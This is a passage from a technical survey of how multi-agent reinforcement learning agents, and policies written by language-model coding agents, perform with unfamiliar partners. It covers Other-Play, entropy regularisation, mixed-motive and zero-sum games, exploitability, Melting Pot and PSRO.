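J_OP(π) = mean of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ,

where Φ is the set of symmetries, including the one that changes nothing, and φ(π₂) is player 2's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, a policy that always pulls one of the nine better levers scores 0.11 on this measure, because the relabelled partner pulls the same lever only one time in nine. Pulling the 0.9 lever scores 0.9. In the cat and dog game, either code for the light scores 10 with half of the relabellings and −10 with the other half, so it averages 0, while revealing the animal scores 7.

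This measure is closely related to the score with strangers. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes their return, so for any symmetry ψ,

J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = J(ψ(π₁), ψφ(π₂)).

If ψ and φ are independent random draws from Φ, then so are ψ and ψφ. J_OP is therefore the expected return of two agents whose runs reached the same solution but with independently chosen labels. Other-Play in effect trains agents to score well with partners from other runs, as long as those partners differ only by a relabelling.

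The paper compared Other-Play with ordinary training in Hanabi, with 12 runs for each version. All versions scored about 24 with training partners.

| Training in Hanabi | With strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.52 | 0.89 |
| Other-Play | 15.32 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary, with an extra prediction task | 17.65 | 0.27 |
| Other-Play, with the extra task | 22.07 | 0.08 |

The extra task was to predict whether each of the agent's own cards was playable, ready to discard or still unknown. Used alone, this task lowered the loss more than Other-Play did, although it makes no use of symmetries. The paper's explanation is that the task encourages agents to act on what the hints literally say about the cards. With Other-Play alone, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other runs, but incompatible strategies appeared as the networks became more complex.

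Other-Play helped much less in Overcooked V2. Gessler and colleagues point out that no single set of symmetries fits every kitchen, so someone has to work them out for each layout. In these six layouts, the symmetries were swaps of the recipes' ingredients.

| Kitchen | With training partners | With strangers | Loss | Change in score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 149 | 47 | 0.68 | +11 |
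| Demo Cook Wide | 162 | 62 | 0.62 | +22 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 122 | 4 | 0.97 | +59 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 121 | −9 | 1.07 | +3 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | 121 | −3 | 1.02 | +78 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | 175 | −11 | 1.06 | +19 |

With Other-Play, the mean score with strangers rose in every kitchen, though the change in Grounded Coordination Ring was too small to be meaningful. In the four kitchens with a button or feedback, the score with strangers ended up close to 0, so Other-Play mostly stopped strangers from doing damage but did not get them to cooperate. It also lowered the score with training partners by between 19 and 43 points.

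One possible reason is that some conflicting conventions stay the same when ingredients are swapped. Suppose there are two recipes, each using a different ingredient. A cook could signal which recipe to make by putting either the wanted ingredient or the unwanted one on the counter. Swapping the ingredients changes neither rule, so Other-Play gives no basis for choosing between them, and cooks who follow different rules will get every dish wrong.

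In nine-card Yokai, Other-Play scored 4.8 with strangers, the highest of any method that Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained. In a harder version, where players have to remember the colours of the cards they have looked at, it scored 0.0 with both kinds of partner.

The method's main practical limit is that it requires knowing the symmetries in advance. Forkel and colleagues mention an algorithm that learns them from the game, but it finds approximate symmetries and may miss some.

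### More randomness in training

Forkel and colleagues found that a single number in ordinary training, the entropy coefficient α, can have much of the same effect without a list of symmetries. Entropy measures how random a choice is. If an agent picks action a with probability p(a), the entropy is −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is 0 when the agent always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The coefficient α sets how much weight training gives to high entropy relative to reward.

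Every finite shared-reward game has a threshold for α above which exact policy-gradient training, which repeatedly moves the policy in the direction that most improves it, provably ends at the same joint policy from any starting point. The proof assumes a tabular softmax policy, which stores a separate number θ(a | h) for every action a after every possible history h of what the agent has seen and done, and picks each action with probability proportional to exp θ(a | h). Because every run ends at the same joint policy, and every symmetry of the game leaves that policy unchanged, agents from different runs are interchangeable and earn as much with strangers as with training partners.

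The proof starts from infinite α, where rewards no longer matter and training has only one resting point, choosing at random. Forkel and colleagues show that when α is finite but large, there is still exactly one resting point, close to random play, and training reaches it from any starting point. This resting point must be symmetric. Relabelling it also gives a resting point, and since there is only one, the relabelled policy must be the same as the original.

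An agent that plays almost at random is a poor partner, but its policy still contains useful information. At the resting point,

θ(a | h) = Q(a | h) / α − a constant for each history,

where Q(a | h) is the expected return from taking action a after history h when everyone otherwise keeps to the trained policies. The action with the highest expected return is therefore also the most probable one, even if only by a little. After training, researchers can make each agent always take its most probable action, which removes the randomness without reintroducing an arbitrary convention.

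The theorem covers only tabular policies that follow exact gradients in infinitely small steps, which is not how real agents learn. No table could hold every history in Hanabi, so agents use neural networks, and they learn in finite steps from noisy estimates of the gradient. An earlier version of the paper included a proof for finite, noisy steps with a tabular policy, but Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in it and published an erratum. They still believe the claim but have not been able to repair the proof.

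The form of the entropy bonus also matters. Some methods, unlike PPO, also reward an agent for reaching later situations in which its choices will be random. In one variant of their three-action game, Forkel and colleagues add a second round of ten meaningless actions, which the players reach only by agreeing on one of the two risky actions. With this kind of bonus, a higher coefficient makes settling on a risky action more attractive, because it leads to ten more equally good options.

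### High entropy in Hanabi, Yokai and the cat and dog game

In two-player Hanabi, results with neural networks matched the prediction well. Independent PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0.05 scored 24.48 with training partners and 24.45 with strangers, a loss of 0.001, compared with 0.370 at a coefficient of 0.01. The best earlier method, designed specially for playing with strangers, had scored 24.30 with strangers. The gap was larger in five-player teams, even at a coefficient of 0.08. One network type scored 23.32 with training partners and 21.27 with strangers, though another scored 23.73 and 23.59.

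Networks without memory needed much higher coefficients, and therefore more randomness, to become compatible than networks with memory did. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees only the latest observation has to convey more with each move, which requires more specialised conventions.

Forkel and colleagues also tried the original Overcooked kitchens, where earlier studies had used coefficients of at most 0.1. The score with strangers sometimes kept improving as the coefficient rose to 0.5. Researchers who never tried values that high could easily have concluded that independent PPO cannot play with strangers in these games.

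In Yokai, the gap closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the agents no longer learned to play well. At the setting Ruhdorfer and colleagues reported, high entropy lowered the loss from 0.79 to 0.45.

The cat and dog game shows how this can happen. When the penalty for revealing the animal is 3 points, high-entropy agents learn to reveal it and earn 7 with any partner. When the penalty is 8, they end the game for 1 point, even though revealing the animal would still earn them 2.

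The resting-point formula explains the difference. At α = 8, a Bob who has seen the animal guesses correctly 71% of the time, guesses wrongly 6% of the time and otherwise ends the game, so he scores 6.8 points on average. Revealing therefore nets Alice 3.8 points when the penalty for it is 3, but loses her 1.2 when the penalty is 8. Lowering α would make Bob more reliable, and below about 4 revealing would be worthwhile even with a penalty of 8. But by the same formula, the agents treat the two states of the light alike only when α is above about 8. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments with a penalty of 3, Bob still read a meaning into the light at α = 7.9 and had stopped by 8.1. With a penalty of 8, then, no value of α both prevents a private code and makes revealing worthwhile for Alice.

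Making the agents take their most probable actions after training cannot fix this, because Alice has already learned to prefer ending the game to revealing. Yokai may have a similar problem, since a player has to rely on their partner over many moves and the partner's randomness spoils plans that would otherwise work.

High entropy can also remove the loss without producing the best policy. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which two players earn 3 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 points if both choose the third, and nothing if they differ. With high entropy, the first two actions look equally good and better than the third. Agents that pick one of those two at random match half the time and earn 1.5 points on average, although always choosing the third would earn 2. Other-Play would find the third action, because it scores a policy by how well it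 does with a relabelled partner.

### Policies that language models write as code

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported much smaller losses in Overcooked V2 and Yokai using coding agents, which are language models with standard programming tools. The model reads the rules of the game, writes a policy as a program, tests it in self-play, and uses the results to revise it for up to two hours. It cannot see the game's source code, and its tools give it no access to the internet. The finished program then plays without the model's help.

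Each model had six runs, each started in a fresh session with instructions that were worded differently but meant the same thing. The model's task was to write a policy that would do well with partners from other, independent runs. It couldn't test against such partners, so it had to judge which of its programs would work best with them.

| Kitchen | Claude Fable 5.1: partners / strangers | Loss | GPT-6 Astra: partners / strangers | Loss |
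|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 200 / 196 | 0.02 | 198 / 191 | 0.04 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 212 / 203 | 0.04 | 213 / 211 | 0.01 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 134 / 134 | 0.00 | 138 / 137 | 0.01 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 158 / 130 | 0.18 | 152 / 150 | 0.01 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | 174 / 172 | 0.01 | 161 / 155 | 0.04 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | 231 / 218 | 0.06 | 214 / 177 | 0.17 |

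No method that Gessler and colleagues tested had scored above 112 with strangers in any of these kitchens. In nine-card Yokai, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 with training partners and 7.3 with strangers, which gives a loss of 0.03, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0 with both. With 16 cards, where independent PPO had scored nothing, both models scored 8.0 with strangers.

The Test-Time Protocol scores are the most surprising, because no fixed signal can work there with every unfamiliar partner. Chirra and colleagues found that the programs monitored their partner's responses and switched signals when one was not working. Two programs that start with conflicting codes can therefore reach a common one before the episode ends.

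Coding agents did not do best in ordinary two-player Hanabi. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 20.55 with training partners and 19.50 with strangers, and GPT-6 Astra scored 19.69 and 19.43. These losses are small, but independent PPO with high entropy scores about 5 points more than either agent when paired with strangers. Chirra and colleagues think that programs have trouble tracking what a long series of hints implies, which neural networks learn to do from billions of steps of play.

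### An earlier study with the opposite result

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* had found that policies written by language models coordinate badly even in very simple games. It tested older models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in nine small environments. These models were also told how they would be paired with strangers and instructed to do well in those pairings, but their policies still did clearly worse with strangers than with training partners.

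In the cat and dog game, the models identified revealing the animal as safe but tended not to give up reward to do it. Many relied on an ordering instead. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit lamp meant a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit lamp meant a cat. Both rules seem natural, but they give the lamp opposite meanings. Even a shared rule about alphabetical order would fail between languages, since the German word for dog, *Hund*, comes before the word for cat, *Katze*.

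Chirra and colleagues attribute the different results to better models and to the chance to revise. The models in the earlier study wrote each policy in a single attempt. When GPT-6 Astra was also limited to one attempt, it still beat the strongest trained networks in nine of ten environments, which suggests that the model itself made a difference. Revision raised its score with strangers further, from 151 to 191 in Demo Cook Simple and from 5.7 to 7.3 in nine-card Yokai. Across three models and ten environments, revised policies did better with strangers than single-attempt policies in 25 of 30 comparisons.

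But the two studies used different games, so the newer results do not show that coding agents now solve the nine small environments. The earlier study also had some newer models choose moves directly in the cat and dog game. Those results show that a stronger model is not always a better partner. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 reveal the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

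### A different objective and shared knowledge

The coding agents' low losses are at least partly due to their objective, so they do not mean that independent learners have stopped depending on their training partners. An independent learner is rewarded only for what it earns with its training partner, and a private code is often the best way to earn more. Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents a different goal from the start. They also repeated the Overcooked V2 experiment with the same models, tools and time limit, but told the agents to maximise only their score with training partners. More capable models then scored higher with training partners, but the gap between their scores with training partners and with strangers was also larger. The same models therefore develop specialised conventions when the task rewards such conventions.

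Prior knowledge is another difference. PPO agents start from random weights, while every run of a coding agent starts from the same language model. Two runs may choose the same signal simply because the model has the same habits each time. The loss is then low for the same reason as in the matching game when every run settles on A, and it reveals little about partners with other habits. (Policies by different models do turn out to be largely compatible.)

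The models might also have read about these kitchens. Claude Fable 5.1 could name all six, but GPT-6 Astra could name none and could not describe their coordination problems. No model could draw a layout exactly. Chirra and colleagues also built two new kitchens. In the first, independent PPO scored 90 with training partners and 31 with strangers, a loss of 0.66, while GPT-6 Astra scored 74 and 66, a loss of 0.11. In the second, independent PPO scored 80 and 36, a loss of 0.55, while GPT-6 Astra scored 81 and 77, a loss of 0.05. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, though general knowledge of what actions usually mean may well contribute.

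The coding agents are still a useful benchmark for independent learners, because they show how much of the loss is unavoidable in a given game. In Demo Cook Simple, agents that did not train together can score 196, so the game does not force PPO agents down to 36. In Grounded Coordination Simple, the coding agents scored 134 to 138 with their own training partners, against 154 for PPO. That difference of 16 to 20 points is roughly what agents lose by doing without private conventions.

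### A study that found no loss

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, came to a more favourable view of independent learning. They used HeMAC, an environment in which two drones chase moving targets and two observers help find them. Each agent had its own PPO policy. The agents averaged 125.06 with their training partners. When a policy trained earlier with DDQN, a variant of Q-learning, replaced one randomly chosen agent in each episode, the average was 129.38, a proportional loss of −0.03.

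This is weak evidence that the true loss is near zero. The standard deviations were 141.62 and 153.70, larger than the means themselves, and the paper does not give the number of test episodes or training runs. If each mean came from 100 episodes, a 95% interval for the loss would run from about −0.36 to 0.29, so the agents could be losing more than a quarter of their reward. Variation between training runs would widen the interval further.

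The test was also mild because three of the four agents were still training partners, and three agents that coordinate well can often still perform the task when the fourth does not coordinate with them. If the four original agents contributed equally and the substitute contributed nothing, the return would fall by a quarter, or about 31 points, which is small compared with the variation between episodes.

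The comparison also does not isolate the effect of having trained together, because the substitute learned by a different method. If the substitute was better at the game than the agent it replaced, its skill could have made up for any misunderstanding. Average scores rose with the substitute for all three training methods in the study. Greater skill could explain this, but so could chance.

LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent learning itself protects against over-specialisation, because each agent's partners keep changing as they learn and so the agent never has a fixed target to adapt to. But the laser tag agents also had separate networks and partners that kept learning, and they still lost a third or more of their reward when paired with agents they had not trained with. Learning partners may slow specialisation, but they do not prevent it.

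The paper's other comparison is inconclusive. PPO with shared weights scored −4.20 with training partners and 6.00 with the substitute, so it never learned the game, and its failure with the substitute may have nothing to do with over-specialisation. A more direct test would be to train some agents with partners that keep learning and others with frozen partners.

A simpler explanation is that in HeMAC, when an observer spots a target, nearby drones automatically see it too. The observer doesn't have to signal anything, so there is no code for a new partner to misread. HeMAC also gives drones and observers different rewards, so it is only loosely comparable to games in which all agents receive the same reward.

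### When to expect a loss

A loss is most likely when a game has several good strategies that do not fit together. In two of the five original Overcooked kitchens, ordinary PPO agents lost almost nothing. They scored 259 with training partners and 257 with partners from other runs in Cramped Room, and 278 with both in Asymmetric Advantages. Gessler and colleagues think these kitchens have few high-scoring strategies, so separate runs learn to play in similar ways. The other three kitchens had losses of 0.31, 0.55 and 0.64, even though both cooks could see everything.

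Hidden information adds to the risk if players have to share it through signals with no fixed meaning, as in the six Overcooked V2 kitchens. It adds little in games like HeMAC, which pass the information on automatically. If a game penalizes mistakes, each misunderstanding lowers the shared reward more.

Agents trained with a low entropy coefficient and rewarded only for success with their training partners are the most likely to depend on those partners. Having no memory makes this worse. Extra training on the literal meaning of what an agent observes helps, as the card-prediction task did in Hanabi, and so does an objective that includes success with unfamiliar partners.

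Researchers can often predict the loss by comparing the best return that needs no prior agreement with the best return under a private convention. If the private convention has the higher return, as in the lever game and the cat and dog game, ordinary training favours it. But a loss can also arise even when a private convention has no advantage. In Demo Cook Simple, coding agents got higher returns with strangers than PPO agents got with their own training partners, so PPO had failed to find a policy that was better with both strangers and training partners.

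## What the loss shows in mixed-motive and competitive games

When players have separate rewards, one may gain what another loses. The two-player JPC matrix adds their returns, so the loss can be zero or negative even when one player exploits the other. Sensible self-defence can also raise the loss.

### What the tag count leaves out

In laser tag, a tagged player loses no points, so the players' summed return is the number of tags. On the small2 map, agents that had trained together made about 30 tags an episode, while agents from separate training runs made about 20. Lanctot and colleagues treat the drop as a failure of coordination, but players also score less when their opponents are harder to hit.

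Agents have an indirect reason to dodge, because being tagged sends them to a spawn point and may make them lose a good firing position. Suppose an agent learns to dodge in a particular way and its training partner learns to hit it anyway. A stranger may keep missing, so the number of tags falls. The number could also fall because two training partners have developed habits that keep bringing them face to face, while a stranger searches in the wrong places. The tag count fits both explanations, but researchers could distinguish them by recording how often the players see each other and how many of their shots hit.

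### A prisoner's dilemma with a negative loss

In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0.

If every run learns to defect, every summed entry is 2 and the loss is 0. The agents are fully interchangeable, but they earn a third of what they could. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that agents trained only against one other learner ended in mutual defection, while agents trained with a mixed pool of partners cooperated. If defectors from separate runs also defect against each other, training against a single learner would have a loss of about 0 even though it failed to produce cooperation.

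Suppose there are two runs, where both agents from run 0 always cooperate and both agents from run 1 always defect. Each entry shows player 1's return plus player 2's.

| | Player 2 from run 0 | Player 2 from run 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 0 | 3 + 3 = **6** | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Player 1 from run 1 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 = **2** |

The diagonal mean is 4 and the off-diagonal mean is 5, so the loss is (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25. Agents that did not train together earn more in total on average, but the cooperator's return falls from 3 to 0 when it plays with the defector.

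Separate tables for each player do not solve this. Player 1 averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 with training partners and (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 with strangers, which again gives a loss of −0.25, and player 2's figures are the same. Each player's average with strangers combines the cooperator's 0 with the defector's 5, so the exploitation is visible only in the individual entries.

Even the sign of the loss depends on the exact payoffs. If a lone defector earned 4 instead of 5, and two defectors earned 2 each instead of 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The same four policies would then have means of 5 and 4, and a loss of 0.2.

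The loss also rises if the cooperator retaliates against a defector. Suppose the original game lasts 100 rounds and each agent from run 0 cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. Against a defector, it earns nothing in the first round and 1 point in each later round. Two strangers together average (5 + 99 × 2)/100 = 2.03 points a round, compared with 4 for training partners, so the loss is 0.49. A researcher who chose the method with the lowest loss would therefore prefer the cooperator that lets itself be exploited.

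Runs that differ only in their seed can diverge in this way. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a run in which two agents learned to cooperate using LOLA, a method that accounts for how the other player will learn. Four more runs with the same settings but different seeds produced no lasting cooperation. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports five runs of the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins of two colours. A third agent rewarded and punished the players to encourage cooperation, but how much they cooperated still varied substantially between runs.

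Averages can also conceal differences between learning methods. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) matched three methods that train an agent to influence its opponent's behaviour. They played a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, and each row shows the rewards of one method:

| Rewards of | Against Shaper | Against GS | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | **16.48** | 28.61 | 7.32 |
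| GS | 20.23 | **0** | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | **16.25** |

The diagonal mean is 10.91 and the off-diagonal mean is 10.75, which would give a loss of only 0.015. Yet Shaper earned over 70% more against GS than against Shaper, and less than half as much against M-FOS. The players here differ in method as well as in seed, but averaging would also hide such differences between seeds.

Cooperation between language models can also depend on the partner. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models in a prisoner's dilemma. The three larger ones always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, mostly defected, and its larger partners then defected too. With the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, these results would give a loss of about 0.2, all of it from pairings with the small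 model. The larger models were right to defect against the small one, since cooperating with a defector earns nothing. Both the cooperation and the defection weakened when the models reasoned step by step before choosing.

### Why the measure fails in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, every summed entry is 0, so the proportional loss is 0 divided by 0. If the game instead awards 1 point for a win and 0 for a defeat, every entry is 1 and the loss is 0 for any set of agents.

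Looking at one player's returns doesn't help if the roles are interchangeable. Suppose each run produces one policy that can play either role. If policy i beats policy j by some margin, then j loses to i by the same margin when they swap roles:

U₁[i][j] = −U₁[j][i].

The off-diagonal entries cancel in pairs, so player 1 averages 0 against opponents from other runs. It also averages 0 on the diagonal, where each policy plays a copy of itself. For example, three training runs on rock-paper-scissors might produce one policy that plays only rock, one that plays only paper and one that plays only scissors. Every game within a run is then a tie and every game between runs has a winner, but both averages are 0.

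If each role has its own network, the two averages can differ by chance in a small set of runs. Their expected values are still equal, because training is equally likely to produce a given policy for either role.

When players have unequal roles, such as attacker and defender, one player's average can change, but the other's then changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the attacker does worse against defenders it did not train with, it had adapted to its training partner more successfully than that partner had adapted to it. If both had adapted equally well, the effects could cancel in the mean, so the spread of individual entries is more informative.

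### Equilibria that mix and equilibria that clash

Perfect learners would show no loss in any entry in a two-player zero-sum game. All such games have a property described by John Nash called interchangeability, which means that if each player picks its policy from a different equilibrium, the result is also an equilibrium.

To see why, let u(x, y) be player 1's return, which player 2 wants to make as small as possible. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

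u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y).

The first step of the chain holds because x is a best response to y, so switching to x′ cannot raise player 1's return. The second holds because y′ is a best response to x′, so replacing y with y′ cannot raise that return either. The remaining two steps repeat these arguments with the two equilibria swapped. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four returns are equal. If an entry differs from the others, then at least one run has not reached an equilibrium.

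Two of the four steps rely on player 2 wanting player 1 to do badly, so the argument fails in games where that isn't true. In the matching game, both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, but they earn nothing if one chooses A and the other chooses B. The same problem can occur in a zero-sum game with three players. If the third player has to pay the other two their winnings, the returns add up to 0, but the other two can still fail to match.

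The same happens when players prefer different agreements. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) analyses a game in which two players choose between concerts of Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, player 1 earns 4 and player 2 earns 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each earns 2. If they choose differently, they earn nothing. Both agreements are equilibria, and neither is better for both players.

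If half of the runs settle on each concert, training partners earn a combined 4.5 points on average, while agents from different runs earn 2.25. The expected loss is 0.5 even though every agent is playing a best response to its training partner, so the loss here does not indicate imperfect learning.

There is also no obvious way to choose one agreement for everyone. Bach gives the higher total return (5 rather than 4), but Stravinsky gives more to the player who earns less (2 rather than 1). Tossing a coin that both players can see earns them 3 and 1.5 on average, which gives the highest product of their returns. Stastny and colleagues point out that companies might train negotiating agents on different ideas of fairness and find that the agents cannot reach a deal. Joint policy correlation could miss this problem, because if one company's runs all use the same idea of fairness, they may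 have a loss of 0 and still fail with another company's agents.

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can switch between norms depending on the circumstances. In experiments, these agents cooperated more, but making an agent more willing to settle can also make it easier to exploit.

### Territory Paint Wars

Two opponents can remain evenly matched while their play against others gets worse. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) used PPO to train two agents with separate networks to compete on a 10 × 10 grid. Agents paint the squares they stand on and can lock a square so that the opponent can't repaint it. The agent with more squares after 250 steps wins.

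After 8,000 training episodes, one of the agents won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. After 12,000 episodes, it won only 21.6%. Throughout this decline, it still won about half of its games against its training partner. Singh attributes the decline to each agent adapting so closely to the other that it could no longer cope with different play.

The average win rate between runs would probably not have signaled the collapse either, since it stays near 50% in a symmetric game regardless of how well the agents play. Singh did not pair agents across runs, and the evidence for the collapse comes from a single run.

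The training reward complicates the explanation because an agent could collect more reward while winning less often. Winning is zero-sum, but agents also earned 0.1 points per square gained and 0.5 per new lock, while the final result was worth only 1 point either way. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in another single run, Singh removed the reward for winning but included some random opponents in training, and the agent beat the random opponent in 87.1% of games.

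Singh tried to fix this by using a random opponent in 20% of training episodes. Ten runs then averaged 77.1% against the random opponent, with results from 55.7% to 93.9%. Even the lowest result was well above the earlier 21.6%. But the agents had trained against the opponent used in the test, so the result does not show that they could handle unfamiliar ones.

### Exploitability and fixed opponents

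Beating a random opponent is a low bar. A much harder test is to find out how well the best possible opponent could do. Lanctot and colleagues use a measure called NashConv, which for a set of policies π is

NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [max uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)].

Here uᵢ is player i's expected return, π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies, and the maximum is over all policies πᵢ′ available to player i. The formula sums what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies. It is 0 only at a Nash equilibrium. With two players, Lanctot and colleagues call it exploitability.

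Two rock-paper-scissors agents that always play rock tie every game, but either could gain 1 point by switching to paper, so their exploitability is 2. If both choose all three moves with equal probability, their exploitability is 0.

In a two-player zero-sum game, if a pair of agents has exploitability ε, neither agent's return against any opponent can fall more than ε below its return against its training partner. Joint policy correlation gives no such guarantee, because it is measured only against opponents from the other training runs.

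The guarantee does not extend to other games. Two agents that always choose A in the matching game have a NashConv of 0 but earn nothing with a partner that chooses B. In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors have a NashConv of 0, while two unconditional cooperators have a NashConv of 4 because each could gain 2 points by defecting. A low NashConv in these games shows only that no player would gain much by changing strategy alone, not that the agents play well together.

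Exact best responses are also infeasible to compute in most large games, though not in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. Researchers can instead train a new agent against the frozen policies. Its gain is only a lower bound on what a best response would gain, because training may miss a better response. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, trained such "exploiters" for up to a billion steps against fixed players. In two competitive games, some exploiters did worse than agents that had never met those players, apparently because the players were too strong to learn against from scratch.

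A fixed panel of outside opponents is easier to use, but it can rank methods differently from exploitability. In two-player Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues compared their method, which trains agents against mixtures of policies, with neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average of its past behaviour. Neural fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower exploitability, but the mixture-trained agents won more against a fixed panel of a random player and two versions of a strong poker program. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned to recognise and use their opponents' mistakes. An equilibrium policy is safe against every opponent but may take little advantage of a weak one.

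### Social dilemmas with unfamiliar players

Leibo and colleagues also built Melting Pot, a set of 21 games for two to sixteen players with more than 80 test scenarios. Each scenario adds fixed background players that the tested agents have never met. The score is the mean return of the tested agents alone, so gains by the background players cannot offset the tested agents' losses. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

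Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of agents, each with an ordinary version that maximised its own reward and a "prosocial" version that shared rewards with the other players during training. In Stag Hunt and in a version of the concert game, two of the prosocial methods matched their ordinary versions with training partners, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them, much like the unconditional cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. But in Clean Up, where berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play.

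These results do not isolate the effect of changing partners, because the background players often pursued different goals from the tested agents. Joint policy correlation keeps the training method the same. Each kind of agent was also trained only once per game, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the seed.

A 2023 contest revealed another weakness of the score. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) evaluated entries from 23 teams in 51 new scenarios. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline, and the winner used hand-written rules instead of learning. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the winner's agents began a game about claiming territory with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. This private code was useful because strangers did not know it. The agents treated any neighbour that did not perform the sequence as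 a stranger and tried to attack it.

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background players with low returns. In one recorded game, two agents from the same entry eliminated the only stranger and then divided the territory between themselves. The contest score rewarded this because it ignored the stranger's return. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several measures of welfare would have been better than one. A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (2025), found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability.

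Another problem is that a mean return over different kinds of strangers can depend heavily on the mix. The contest's practice scenarios for the prisoner's dilemma included players who always cooperated, players who always defected, and players who cooperated until someone had defected against them once or twice, then retaliated for the rest of the game. Always defecting exploits the unconditional cooperators but provokes the retaliators, so researchers should report the returns separately for each kind of partner.

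The organisers' next contest used language-model agents in negotiations and collective action problems. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that the 2024 entries were still far from cooperating reliably with varied partners.

### Measuring the partner's influence directly

A measure from 2023 avoids the cancellation of gains and losses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, define the level of influence as the information that one player's return carries about which policy the other player is using. If Alice uses policy a, Bob uses policy b and R is Alice's return, it is

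I = Σ P(a) · P(b) · KL(P(R | a, b) ‖ P(R | a)), summing over a and b.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The level of influence is 0 if Bob's policy makes no difference to Alice's returns. If Alice always plays rock, and Bob is equally likely to be an agent that always plays rock, one that always plays paper or one that always plays scissors, the result reveals Bob's policy completely. The level of influence is then at its maximum for three equally likely policies, even though Alice's average return is 0.

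Chen and colleagues estimated this for four Melting Pot games, including the prisoner's dilemma, on four maps each. They compared it with how much agents improved when they trained with a more varied set of partners. The correlation across maps was between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the game. But with only four maps per game, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for Chicken does. The values are also not comparable between games.

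The estimate measures something different from joint policy correlation. For each of Bob's runs, Chen and colleagues compared nine versions saved from early to late in training, so much of the measured influence may come from Bob's skill instead of his conventions. The estimate also doesn't show whether Alice does better or worse with the partner she trained with.

Measuring how much agents affect each other could help to explain a low loss. Chen and colleagues note that cars affect each other less on a highway than at a roundabout. The driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* did about as well with strangers as with training partners. Each agent had its own destination. It earned 1 point for getting there and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. In the study's main test, driving in Singapore after learning from traffic in Boston, half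 of the scenes began with three vehicles or fewer, on maps with about 10 kilometres of lanes. If the test with strangers used similar scenes, many cars may hardly have needed to react to each other. A low loss would be better evidence that the agents shared conventions if they also influenced each other strongly.

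## Training against a mixture of policies to lower the loss

In all four Melting Pot games that Chen and colleagues tested, agents trained with a larger population of partners earned more with unfamiliar players. Lanctot and colleagues had already used this idea in a 2017 training method, in which agents train against a mixture of stored policies instead of a single partner. On the laser tag maps, this removed about four fifths of the loss.

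### Policy-space response oracles

The method is called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. "Oracle" is the paper's word for a policy trained as an approximate best response to the other players. PSRO keeps a growing set of policies for each player:

1. Start each player with one policy, which picks its actions at random.
2. Let every combination of stored policies play, and enter each player's mean return in a table.
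3. Use the table to compute a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability distribution over that player's stored policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy. In every training episode, draw the other players' policies from their meta-strategies and keep them frozen.
5. Add the new policies to the sets and go back to step 2.

After training, each agent keeps its whole set of policies and draws one according to its meta-strategy when it plays. Freezing the other players also keeps the environment from changing during training, so step 4 can use any single-agent learning method.

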